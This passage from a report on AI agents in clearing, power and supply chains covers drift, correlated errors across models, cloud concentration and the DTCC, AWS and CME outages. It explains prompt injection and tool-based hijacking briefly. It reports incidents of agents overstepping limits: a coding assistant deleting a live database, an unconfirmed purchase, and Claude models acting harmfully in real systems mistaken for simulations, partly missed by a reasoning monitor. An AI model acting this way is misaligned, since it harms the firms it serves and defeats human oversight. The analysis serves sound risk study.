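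MISO's program failed openly by giving no answer, but a foundation model usually gives one. The Australian Signals Directorate points out that developers typically train language models to produce text that people rate highly, not to recognise questions beyond their knowledge. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their own confidence after each task. Newer models' average confidence was closer to their actual success rate, but on the open-ended research tasks, their ratings were not noticeably better than older models' at separating right answers from wrong ones. A firm that reviewed only the answers an agent was unsure of could therefore miss many of its mistakes.

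Drift is a slower failure, in which a model that was accurate when a firm installed it becomes less accurate as equipment ages or a market changes. Suppose an agent manages 10,000 home batteries that could each store 10 kilowatt-hours when new, or 100 megawatt-hours in total, and commits to supplying the grid with 95 megawatt-hours every evening. If the batteries lose 2% of their capacity each year, they can store 96 megawatt-hours after two years but only 94 after three. The agent then falls short of its commitment, although no part has failed and no day looked much different from the day before. Knight's old order function became dangerous in a similar way, because it sat unused while the firm changed code it depended on.

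### Hidden instructions and excessive permissions

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as text, and may mistake one for the other. Prompt injection exploits this with hostile text, which can arrive in a quotation or an email as easily as on a website. An agent's software tools can also pass instructions back to the model, according to the Australian Signals Directorate, and agents more often choose tools with persuasive descriptions.

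The damage depends on what the agent has permission to do. In one of the guide's scenarios, a firm lets an agent approve purchases and write to suppliers. To avoid delays, it gives the agent broad access to its finance system, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. These actions appear in the logs as those of a trusted agent, so they trigger no alert. Security specialists call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few permissions acts through a program that has many.

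Broad permissions can also lead to harm without an attacker. Rabanser and colleagues cite two accidents reported in 2025. A coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to, and OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Both agents were technically able to do something they were not supposed to do. Similarly, a purchasing agent told to spend no more than $10,000 could exceed that limit if its bank login allows $10 million.

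### A live system mistaken for a test

Firms rehearse emergencies on copies of their real systems, and an AI agent may not be able to tell the copy from the original. In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The models tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that the systems were real.

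In tests that recreated parts of these incidents, the model behind the most serious one took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world because the tests were simulations.

None of the four incidents involved clearing, power or supply chains, but the same configuration error could happen in those systems. If a clearing house rehearsed a member's default and left the exercise connected to the live market, an agent could follow the exercise correctly and sell real positions.

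Knight made the opposite mistake ten months before its large loss, when it treated test data as real. After a weekend disaster-recovery test in October 2011, one of its trading desks kept using the test data to quote prices automatically on Monday morning. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. The SEC found that Knight corrected the affected system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send erroneous orders.

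### Payments that nobody can take back

On 6 February 2026, an employee of the South Korean cryptocurrency exchange Bithumb entered the prizes for a promotion in bitcoins instead of won. The exchange had meant to give 249 winners a total of 620,000 won, or a little over $400 (Financial News, 2026), but credited them with 620,000 bitcoins, worth about $41 billion. A person made this error and conventional software carried it out, but an AI agent filling in the same form could have made it too. Bithumb's chief executive explained that a system upgrade had omitted the step in which several people approve a payment, according to a later Financial News (2026) report.

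Bithumb held only about 42,000 bitcoins, so most of the credits were entries in its own books, which it could reverse. But users sold 1,788 of the bitcoins before it did so, according to The Free Press Journal's *Regulator Launches Probe Into Bithumb's Accidental Bitcoin Payout*. Three days after the error, Digital Today reported that the exchange had yet to recover 125 bitcoins, worth about 13 billion won. That was 0.02% of the mistaken payout, but roughly 20,000 times what Bithumb had meant to give away. The exchange also paid users about 2.5 billion won in compensation, according to The Korea Times (2026).

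Most coordination has a similar point after which correcting a mistake depends on someone else. A clearing member can withdraw a wrong payment instruction until the bank carries it out. After that, the member must ask the recipient to return the money. The kettle factory can cancel an order cheaply until the supplier starts to make the parts. A distribution company can reconnect a district in minutes, but it cannot undo the losses at a factory whose machines stopped. An error rate that is tolerable in an agent that drafts payments may therefore be far too high in one that releases them.

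### How errors add up along a chain

Suppose an order for thermostats takes twenty steps, from reading the stock record to paying the invoice, and an agent gets each step right 99.5% of the time. The chance that all twenty succeed is 0.995 multiplied by itself twenty times:

0.995²⁰ ≈ 0.905

If an order passes through 20 steps and each step fails once in 200 attempts, about one order in ten contains a mistake. If a check after each step catches and corrects nine errors in ten, the error rate per step falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, and the chance that the whole chain succeeds rises to 0.9995²⁰ ≈ 0.990.

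| Check after each step | Errors left per step | All 20 steps succeed | Faulty orders per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5% | 90.5% | 95 |
| Catches 5 errors in 10 | 0.25% | 95.1% | 49 |
| Catches 9 errors in 10 | 0.05% | 99.0% | 10 |

These figures assume that a mistake at one step does not make a mistake at another more likely. In practice, a wrong stock record might spoil the forecast, the order and the payment together. When errors cluster, more orders come through without any mistake, but the faulty ones contain more mistakes.

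The check must also be independent of the agent, or it will miss the errors the agent is most likely to make. Anthropic, for example, ran new monitors on the records of its incidents. One type, which read the models' written reasoning, would have missed the most serious case because the reasoning led it to classify the setting as a simulation. Agents at different firms can also share such a blind spot, in which case the error is not confined to one firm.

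The 99.5% is only an illustration. To be 95% confident that its own agent fails less than once in 200 attempts, a firm would need to see about 600 successes in a row. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times under the same conditions and scored consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

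All 15 models were inconsistent, often completing a task on one try and failing it on another. In customer service, they most often broke the rules by making a wrong charge or refund, though the newest models broke the rules least often. The study used only two benchmarks, and the customer-service part had only 26 tasks, so it is too narrow a basis for predicting how a margin agent would perform. But it is a good reason not to trust an agent with payments after one successful demonstration.

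### Why a person may not catch the fault

CISA recommends that people stay involved in important decisions about physical equipment, but a supervisor can stop a fault only if they have time to notice it. At Knight, senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the firm's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. In the 90 minutes before the opening, Knight's computers had also sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but these were not designed as alerts and staff generally did not read them.

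Sending staff more alerts can make human oversight worse. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day and gets 50 of them wrong, and a monitor flags 90% of the wrong actions and 2% of the right ones. Staff receive 45 correct alerts and 199 false ones. When four in five alerts are false, people start to dismiss them without checking them properly.

People may also assume that all is well when a system raises no alarm. The blackout of 14 August 2003 left 50 million people without power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. It began in the area of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility whose conventional, non-AI alarm software had failed at about 14:14, almost two hours before the outage spread. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that the program had stalled on a single alarm while new data piled up behind it. The rest of the control system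 still collected correct measurements, which operators could have checked by hand. But FirstEnergy had no alert for a failure of the alarm software itself, and nobody in the control room noticed the failure for over an hour.

At 14:32 a neighbouring utility phoned to say that a shared line had briefly disconnected. FirstEnergy's own system had recorded no such event, so the operator dismissed the call as inaccurate or irrelevant. The main server failed at 14:41, and the stalled alarm program moved to a backup server and caused it to fail too. Technical staff restarted the main server at 15:08 and believed they had fixed the problem, but they did not check with the control room, and the alarms were still frozen. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. The technical staff first heard about the missing alarms at 15:42.

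NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the North American body responsible for grid reliability, blames the decisions and omissions of people and organisations, and rejects "the alarm processor failed" as an explanation. This is fair, because the utility FirstEnergy could have trimmed the trees and installed a warning for failed alarms. But keeping staff in the control room was not enough, since they had no reliable way to learn that their tools had stopped working.

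Automation can also erode the skills that people need to take over when it fails. CISA warns of this but offers no measurements. For example, a clerk who used to process 100 margin calls a week might now handle only the one a week that the agent cannot. After two years, the clerk would have had about as much practice as one week of the old job provided. If the agent then failed, the clerk would immediately have to process all 100 calls a week again.

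Finally, people may lack the records to work out what went wrong. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a payment that several agents approve together, with one planning, another retrieving information and a third carrying out the transaction. Each has a narrow task and the logs are fragmented, so it may be impossible to tell which agent caused an error. Running the agents again may not help, because the same prompt can lead to a different action. It can also be unclear who is responsible. Khanna's *Unified by Design* gives the example of an agent that damages equipment by lowering a network's voltage too far. The utility, the vendor or the public authority that oversees the grid might be liable. Meanwhile the utility has to decide, without knowing why the agent failed, whether to switch it back on.

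## Why do many agents built on one model fail together?

When a utility cannot explain why its agent failed, other companies may have the same problem. If their agents run on the same foundation model, they contain the same fault, and the same kind of input could trigger it in all of them, which would be a common-cause failure.

If forty clearing members each use a margin agent that fails on 1% of days, an average of 0.4 agents fail per day, whether or not the agents share a model. If each agent uses its own unrelated model, five or more fail on the same day only about once in 20,000 days. If all forty share one model and every failure comes from that model, all forty fail together on one day in 100 and none fail on the other 99. An inspector who tested only one member's agent would measure the same failure rate in both cases.

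Real agents fall between these extremes. Two firms that use the same model give it different instructions, data and permissions, so they make some mistakes independently. But both are exposed to problems with the model itself. Nagaraj and Lee (2026) give three examples in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*: a bad update, a prompt injection that works on every copy, and a jailbreak, which is an input that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. Another is a gap in the training data, which may not cover a cold spell more severe than any on record.

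### Algorithmic monoculture

Farmers who all plant the same crop variety can lose it to a single disease, and computer-security researchers have long compared networks of identical software to such crops. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) studied the same problem in algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm.

Their result does not require a shock like a crop disease. In their model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each firm can have its own staff rank the candidates or use a ranking from a single vendor, whose algorithm is more accurate than either firm's staff. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available. Suppose the algorithm correctly ranks candidate A first but wrongly ranks C above B. If both firms use the algorithm, they hire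 A and C. If one firm instead relies on its own staff, and they rank B first, the firms hire A and B, and the algorithm's mistake about C does no harm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that two firms using the same algorithm to rank candidates can together hire worse candidates than if both had used their own staff, even when each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. This happens for many kinds of ranking error, at some levels of accuracy.

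The loss may be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a hiring market of this type and concludes that monoculture there does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. That offers some reassurance about everyday inefficiency, but it is less relevant to clearing or power because, unlike a hiring market, these have a common reserve that many simultaneous mistakes can exhaust.

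### Why more agents do not dilute a shared fault

Lenders can't predict whether one borrower will default, but they can rely on the share of defaults among 10,000 unrelated borrowers being nearly constant. Nagaraj and Lee, of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland and the Federal Reserve Board, show what happens to this stability when AI agents share a model. They measure risk by expected shortfall, which is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases, or another chosen share.

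In their common-shock theorem, each agent's loss has two parts. A shared shock costs every agent an amount M and occurs with probability p. The agent's own mistakes cost it a further amount, which is independent of the other agents' losses and has mean m. As the number of agents grows, the expected shortfall of the average loss per agent approaches

M × p / (1 − t) + m, if p is at most 1 − t

Here t sets the share of cases that count as the worst, so t = 99% means the worst 1%.

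In any month, some agents lose more from their own mistakes than others, but the more agents there are, the closer their average loss from these mistakes comes to m. The shock does not average out, because it adds the same loss, M, to every agent at once. With many agents, the average loss is therefore about M + m when the shock occurs and about m when it does not.

The expected shortfall is the average loss over the worst share, 1 − t, of all possible cases. The cases with a shock are the worst and make up a share p of all cases, so the loss M adds M × p / (1 − t) to the average. The loss m occurs in every case, so it adds m. The sum of the two is the formula. If p is greater than 1 − t, every case in the worst share has a shock, and the expected shortfall is M + m.

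Suppose many agents share a model that has a 1% chance of failing each month. A failure costs every agent $100,000, on top of a routine monthly loss of $1,000. The mean monthly loss per agent is 0.01 × $100,000 + $1,000 = $2,000, but in the worst 1% of months the average is $101,000. If 10,000 agents each had a separate 1% chance of losing the $100,000, the mean would still be $2,000, but the worst 1% of months would average only about $2,300 per agent. Sharing the model therefore makes the worst months more than forty times as costly without changing the mean loss.

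The mathematics is sound and not very new. Nagaraj and Lee note that it resembles a standard result about loan portfolios, in which one economic factor affects all borrowers. How well the mathematics describes real agents is much less certain. They call the monograph preliminary, speak for themselves, not the Federal Reserve, and use illustrative parameters throughout. In their example, the formula gives an expected shortfall of 0.75 against a mean loss of 0.18, and a simulation with up to 2,048 agents settles at 0.752. The simulation confirms the algebra but does not measure how often a real model fails or how much loss it causes. They describe estimating such quantities as the central open problem.

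The theorem also assumes that the shock hits every agent in the same period. If a fault appeared at one clearing member in March and at the next in May, the other members would have time to switch their agents off.

### What a second model changes

Now split the agents equally between two models, each of which fails in 1% of months, independently of the other. When one model fails, half the agents lose 100 each, so the average loss across all agents is 50, plus the usual 1. Both models fail together in 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of months, and exactly one fails in 1.98%. The worst 1% of months consists of the 0.01% with a double failure and another 0.99% with a single one:

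(0.0001 × 100 + 0.0099 × 50) / 0.01 + 1 = 51.5

The second model therefore cuts the average loss in the worst 1% of months from 101 to 51.5. But the average loss in the worst 5% of months is 21 with either one model or two, because the second model makes failures half as large and almost twice as frequent, and the worst 5% includes all of them. With ten models, failures occur in more than 5% of months, so the worst 5% no longer includes them all and its average falls too.

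| Independent models | Months with a failure | Mean loss | Average in worst 1% | Average in worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 2 | 101 | 21 |
| 2 | 2.0% | 2 | 51.5 | 21 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 2 | 15.4 | 11.9 |

For a clearing house or a grid, the size of a single failure can matter more than the total loss from all failures, because reserves cover losses only up to a limit. Suppose the reserves can absorb an average loss of 60 per agent. With one model, they run out in one month in 100. With two, they run out only when both models fail, which happens in one month in 10,000, but smaller disruptions become almost twice as common.

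### Are models from different companies independent?

A second model helps only if it fails at different times from the first. Since 2025, several research groups have tested this by giving many language models the same questions and comparing their mistakes. Most found that the mistakes of models from different companies are far from independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. It used two public sets of multiple-choice results, one with 349 models and 12,032 questions and the other with 71 models and 14,042 questions. The wrong answers matched 42% of the time in the larger group of models and 60% in the smaller one, compared with the 13% and 33% expected from random choices. Some of the difference probably arises because certain wrong answers are more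 tempting than others, but a tempting input could mislead real agents in the same way.

Two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, stood out because they gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them. A firm that used one to check the other would have caught almost none of these shared mistakes.

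Two models from the same company matched more often, but only by about 7 percentage points in the larger group and 2 in the smaller. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their companies and designs differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that removes the agreement expected by chance. Firms that independently choose the best available model may therefore end up with models that make similar mistakes.

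Other researchers report a correlation, which is 0 if two models' errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent opinions that n models with an average correlation r are worth:

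n / (1 + (n − 1) × r) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

All nine models were wrong on the same 51 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. Adding more models with the same correlation of 0.39 could never provide the equivalent of more than 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6, independent opinions.

Errors are more strongly correlated on numerical estimates and forecasts, which are closer to the work of a purchasing or battery agent. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports that, on rough numerical estimates, the errors in two answers from the same small model correlated at 0.91, and those in answers from two different models at 0.59. By the formula above, thirty answers from one model are worth 1.1 independent answers, and thirty from different models are worth 1.65.

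*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. If the kettle shop, the distributor and the factory each bought forecasts from a different company, all three could still overestimate demand in the same month.

One exception is Claude and Gemini, whose errors had a correlation of only 0.12 across 62 tasks in *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), while a group of other models averaged 0.90. But the correlation between Claude and Gemini was 0.74 in the forecasting test. Whether two companies' models fail independently therefore seems to depend on the task and the versions, so a firm that wants a real backup has to measure the correlation on its own work.

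#### How much choosing a different model helps

Low correlation alone does not guarantee few shared mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relationship. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, then

chance that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

One study tested 15 models from five families on true-or-false claims, using the models' internal activity to estimate whether each model treated a claim as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but both models still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for pairs from the same family. With a second way of reading the internal activity, shared errors were slightly more common in mixed pairs (8.9%) than in same-family pairs (8.4%). A model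 from a different family can share just as many mistakes if it is less accurate.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, had more success by choosing models according to how they write. They compressed pairs of answers from 38 models to see how much structure the answers shared, since texts with similar structure take up less space when compressed together. They then chose groups of five models whose answers had little structure in common. By majority vote, these groups gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than equally capable groups. The gain is worthwhile for a method that needs only the models' outputs, but about nine in ten of the wrong answers remain.

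Comparing models in pairs can also underestimate how often they all fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, although the correlations between pairs predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Chen explains the excess with a common shock much like Nagaraj and Lee's, in which some problems are hard for every model and the models err independently on the rest.

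When Chen asked 79 science questions as multiple choice, at least one model answered each question correctly, but when the models had to write their own answers, there were ten that no model answered correctly. An agent that issues an order or a payment instruction usually has to write it rather than choose from a list, so multiple-choice tests may understate how often all the agents fail together.

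#### The two-model example with correlated failures

In a separate test of 15 models, Chen measured average correlations of 0.46 and 0.38 between companies on two sets of questions, and 0.53 and 0.40 within a company. Suppose, then, that the two models in the earlier example have a correlation of 0.4 instead of zero. The chance that both fail in the same month is

0.01 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.41%

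When the two models are not independent, the average loss in the worst 1% of months rises from 51.5 to 71.3. Reserves that can absorb 60 run out about once in 250 months instead of once in 10,000, or about forty times as often. The second model still helps, but it loses most of its value as protection against a systemic fault.

The 0.4 comes from wrong answers to test questions, and none of these researchers measured joint failures of agents in clearing, power or supply chains. The right figure probably depends on the kind of fault. Two companies are unlikely to release bad updates at the same time, so models from different companies may be almost independent for that kind of fault. But if neither model has learned how heat pumps behave in extreme cold, both may underestimate demand on the same night. Nagaraj and Lee add that even agents on unrelated models can fail together by reacting to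 one another.

### The case for a shared model

A shared model also has advantages that could make failures rarer, such as faster repair. When forty clearing members use the same model, its supplier can correct a fault once and send the correction to all of them overnight. With ten models, each of the ten suppliers must check its own model for the fault and fix it, and some may be slow. However, a faulty update to a shared model can break all forty members' agents just as quickly.

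Another advantage of sharing a model is that firms can pool their test results. Ruling out a failure rate of one in 200 takes 600 tests without a failure. If forty firms with the same model each achieved this, their 24,000 successes would rule out a rate of one in 8,000. Firms with different models could not combine their results this way. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real work and that the firms report their failures to one another. Even then, the tests would miss any condition that no firm thought to include.

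Diversity can also lower quality. When Chen let groups of three models vote, the majority scored on average 10 percentage points below the best of the three on hard questions and 2 points below it on easier ones, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Voting is different from giving each firm its own model, but a firm that moves to a weaker model to add diversity will also make more everyday mistakes.

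By the earlier formula, a shared model would have to fail in about 0.5% of months instead of 1% to match two independent models in the worst 1% of months. This would also lower its mean loss from 2 to about 1.5. To match ten independent models, it would have to fail in only 0.14% of months.

Better testing might plausibly halve the failure rate, which would make one well-tested model as good as two ordinary ones by this measure. But it would still exhaust reserves of 60 every time it failed, about once in 200 months. Two independent models would exhaust them once in 10,000 months, but two models with a correlation of 0.4 would exhaust them once in 250, which is hardly better than the single well-tested model. The argument for diversity is therefore strong only if the models fail at different times, however many companies supply them.

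Standardisation could also make audits easier, because one thorough review of a shared model could replace forty superficial ones. Nagaraj and Lee recommend that firms list the base model, the standard instructions and the tool definitions in their inventories, track every version and have each one independently reviewed.

*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) argues that knowledge of a model's risks tends to stay with its developer and the companies that adapt it, probably because of commercial confidentiality. Some risks arise only when a firm combines the model with other software, so the developer may not know about them. A clearing member's auditor could therefore approve the firm's own instructions and permissions without learning of a known weakness in the underlying model. A central review would help only if the developer shared what it knew with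 the reviewers, and any weakness they missed would remain in all forty agents.

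## Which suppliers do these systems share, and what happens when one fails or is attacked?

Even if forty clearing members each chose a different AI model, their agents might still run in the same company's data centres, use the same software to reach their banks and read the same price data. A failure in any of these could stop all forty agents.

### The layers under an agent

The Financial Stability Board divides the supply chain of generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, foundation models and the applications that people use. In clearing, power and purchasing, it helps to split the applications in two. Agent software connects a model to tools and permissions, and a sector platform connects the agent to the rest of its industry. Agents also need live data, such as prices. The layers differ in how soon a supplier's failure would stop an agent:

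| Layer | What it supplies | When a failure would stop an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Processors that train and run models | Months later, when a firm needs more of them |
| Cloud | Rented computers, storage and networks | Within seconds or minutes |
| Model | Interpretation and decisions | At once if the supplier runs it, but not if the firm has its own copy |
| Agent software | Access to tools, permissions and records | At once if the supplier runs it, otherwise after a bad update |
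| Data | Prices, weather, stock levels | Within minutes for prices, hours for weather |
| Sector platform | Trade processing, battery control, ordering | At once |

According to the Financial Stability Board, the market for specialised chips is the most concentrated of the five layers of the AI supply chain. But chips that a firm already uses keep working if their maker closes. A few global companies also control cloud computing, and a cloud failure disrupts the services that depend on it immediately, so it is the more urgent concern for a service that must keep running.

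Firms may not know which suppliers they share. Suppose the kettle factory buys agents from two vendors so that one can replace the other. If both vendors use models that run in the same cloud region, an outage there stops both agents. The Financial Stability Board calls such indirect suppliers "nth-party" providers and considers the risks they pose among the hardest to assess. A firm may not have a contract with the company that trained its model. Large technology companies increasingly sell cloud services and models together, which is convenient for the buyer but makes it harder to replace one without the other.

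### Which dependencies are dangerous?

The Financial Stability Board uses three main tests. A service is critical to a firm if its failure could seriously impair the firm's viability, its critical operations or its ability to meet key legal duties. Concentration means that many firms rely on one or a few suppliers. Substitutability is how easily and quickly a firm can replace the service, and authorities could measure it by the cost and time of switching.

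A shared supplier endangers the whole system only when many members use it, they rely on it for critical work, and they cannot manage without it for as long as the outage lasts. Suppose 30 of the 40 clearing members use the same agent supplier. Ten of them use it only to draft emails, so its failure is critical to 20. If 15 of those can process their margin calls by hand before the deadline, five payments are missing. If the outage lasts until the next day and staff cannot keep up with the manual work, the number could rise to 20. A supplier's market share is therefore not enough to show how serious its failure would be.

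In the 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which the Financial Stability Board summarises, outside suppliers provided 33% of British financial firms' AI uses, up from 17% in 2022. The three largest cloud providers accounted for about three-quarters of cloud use. The top three model providers made up 44% of all the providers that firms named, up from 18% in 2022.

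Although AI supply was already concentrated in 2024, firms rated only about 16% of the AI uses that came from outside suppliers as highly material. These were the firms' own ratings, however, and the use of AI agents has spread since. Few authorities assess how critical AI services are, and the Financial Stability Board found little evidence that any examine in depth how easily those services could be replaced. This gap is important because ease of replacement determined whether five or 20 payments were missing in the example above.

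Open-weight models, which a firm can download and run on its own computers, reduce dependence on the supplier. A clearing member with its own copy could keep using the model if the developer went offline or out of business. It would still be exposed to any fault in the model, and it would need its own hardware.

### DTCC's move to one cloud provider

The American clearing group DTCC is moving part of a critical system to a shared supplier. In the US markets for shares and government bonds, its three clearing subsidiaries are the only CCPs or central securities depositories (which hold securities and record who owns them), so their members have no alternative. In 2024 DTCC's subsidiaries processed transactions worth $3.7 quadrillion, according to DTCC (2026).

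In June 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) allowed the DTCC subsidiaries to run a specified set of core clearing, settlement and risk systems with a single cloud provider. The SEC's *Notice of No Objection to Advance Notices* (2025) does not name the provider, but DTCC announced in April 2026 that it would be AWS, Amazon's cloud business. DTCC plans to move the systems over several years and keep others in its own data centres.

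The argument for the move is that it provides more backups. DTCC's core systems have run in one main data centre, with a second in another region. In the cloud they will have two regions, each with three "availability zones", and each zone consists of several data centres with their own power and network connections. If one zone fails, another in the same region takes over automatically. If the whole region fails, DTCC can switch to the other region, which continuously receives copies of the data. Lynn Bishop, DTCC's chief information officer, argues in the company's *Modernizing Market Infrastructure* (2026) that the cloud will help it isolate problems and recover faster. The SEC agreed that a complete outage should become less likely.

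How much less likely depends on what the sites have in common. If each of n sites is out of action for a share q of the time, independently of the others, and something they all need is out for a share c, then

share of time with a complete outage ≈ qⁿ + c

Suppose each site is down 1% of the time (q), which is deliberately pessimistic, and the common component is down 0.005% of the time (c). Two sites would both be down for 53 minutes a year, and the common component would add 26 minutes, for a total of 79. With six sites, the chance that all fail independently is negligible, but the 26 minutes remain, and adding more sites would not reduce them.

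DTCC's subsidiaries noted in a filing (Federal Register, 2024) that DTCC's own data centres also relied already on a single mainframe supplier and a single supplier of the mainframe's database. They identified a common component in the cloud as well. The provider keeps its regions separate except for the service that controls access permissions, which depends on a single region. If that region fails, existing permissions still work but nobody can change them, so DTCC intends to design its systems to switch regions without changing permissions.

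A second cloud provider would remove more of the shared components, but DTCC argues in its filing that adding one would do more harm than good. It would have to limit its systems to features both providers offer, and its staff would have to master two complicated environments. DTCC also cites a US Treasury report in which no financial institution said it could run core operations across several public clouds. The objection is reasonable, though DTCC would have to pay for the second provider.

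DTCC will keep its own data centres for at least five years and is preparing a second cloud provider in case it needs to leave AWS. These plans would help DTCC replace AWS over months or years if AWS ended the contract, which in most cases it could do only after long notice. They would not help DTCC meet its two-hour recovery target in an outage of a few hours, because the systems that move to AWS will have no backup on DTCC's premises for such short disruptions.

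The SEC compared DTCC's new arrangement with its old one, but the risk to the financial system also depends on which other firms are offline at the same time. Suppose DTCC's own data centres would have failed on one day in 4,000, and the cloud provider fails on one day in 8,000. The move halves the number of outages at DTCC. But if its largest members already use the same provider, DTCC and those members would now fail together on one day in 8,000. Before the move, assuming independent failures, they would have done so on one day in 32 million. DTCC would have outages less often, but fewer firms would be able to help when it did.

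DTCC also uses AWS's AI tools to write and test software, and is piloting AWS agents throughout its development process. These agents do not clear trades, but a mistake they introduce in new code could reach the clearing systems. Six availability zones offer little protection against such a mistake if they all run the same code. Because AWS supplies both the computers and the programming tools, an outage could also take away the tools DTCC needs to respond to it.

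### When the backups share a fault

Four supplier failures between 2023 and 2025, none of them an AI failure, provide evidence of how such dependencies work in practice. The most relevant to DTCC is the AWS outage of October 2025, which happened four months after the SEC's decision.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to the software that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One program regularly drew up a plan listing the current addresses, and three copies of a second program, each in a different availability zone, put the plans into effect. AWS ran three copies to make the system more reliable, but the fault arose because two of them were working at once. On the night of 19 October, one copy fell far behind. Another applied a newer plan and began to delete old ones. The slow copy had checked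 its plan's age only when it started, so at that moment it replaced the newer plan with its own outdated one. The faster copy then deleted the outdated plan, which left the database with no address.

Engineers restored the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes, but it took almost 12 more hours to restore normal service. While the addresses were missing, the system that manages AWS's physical servers had lost its connections to many of them. It tried to reconnect to them all at once, and each attempt took so long that it expired and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, and its engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines selectively. Later, automatic checks tested new servers before their network connections were ready, got inconsistent results and took working equipment out of service. Engineers had to switch off part of the automatic backup system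 to get that capacity back.

The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes measured a disruption of more than 15 hours, and its *AWS Outage Analysis* (2025) lists Slack, Atlassian and Snapchat among the services affected. The separation between regions limited the damage, because customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. Servers already running in Northern Virginia, where the fault occurred, also continued to run.

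But the separation between regions was incomplete. For 94 minutes, some customers could not sign in to AWS's management console, even to manage systems in other regions. Customers of one data-analysis service had trouble in every region because a defect made it consult the access-control service in Virginia. AWS's support centre switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users because a system it relied on returned invalid answers.

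DTCC's design would probably have withstood the longest part of this outage because it reserves computing capacity in advance and would not have needed new servers. DTCC also plans to use sign-on tools from other companies. The sign-in failure is more worrying because it came from the one service DTCC's filing had identified as a common component, and it lasted 94 minutes, most of a two-hour recovery target.

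### A backup that nobody switched on

The exchange company CME Group chose not to switch to its backup site when its main data centre near Chicago overheated in November 2025. CyrusOne, which owns the data centre, said that staff and contractors had not followed the standard procedure for draining cooling towers before freezing weather, and that this overloaded the cooling system (Energy Connects, *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says*, 2025).

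CyrusOne first told clients about emerging problems at 4:19 a.m. Chicago time on 27 November, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME announced at 8:41 that evening that it had halted its markets, according to Doherty, Almeida and colleagues (2025). The halt lasted more than ten hours and disrupted trading in assets from gold to oil. CME planned to move to a data centre near New York, but the information it had suggested a short outage, a person familiar with the matter told Insurance Journal (2025).

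That decision may have been sensible at the start but wrong an hour later. Suppose it takes four hours to switch sites, and there is an 80% chance that engineers will fix the main site in one hour and a 20% chance that they will need ten. Waiting for the repair means an average outage of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 hours, compared with four for switching immediately. But if the main site is still down after an hour, the repair will take another nine, and switching would save five of them. A firm that waits one hour and then switches if necessary has an average outage of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 hours. To achieve this, it has to set the deadline in advance and keep to it even if the supplier promises that the repair is nearly finished. Under DTCC's filing, DTCC's own staff likewise decide whether to switch regions.

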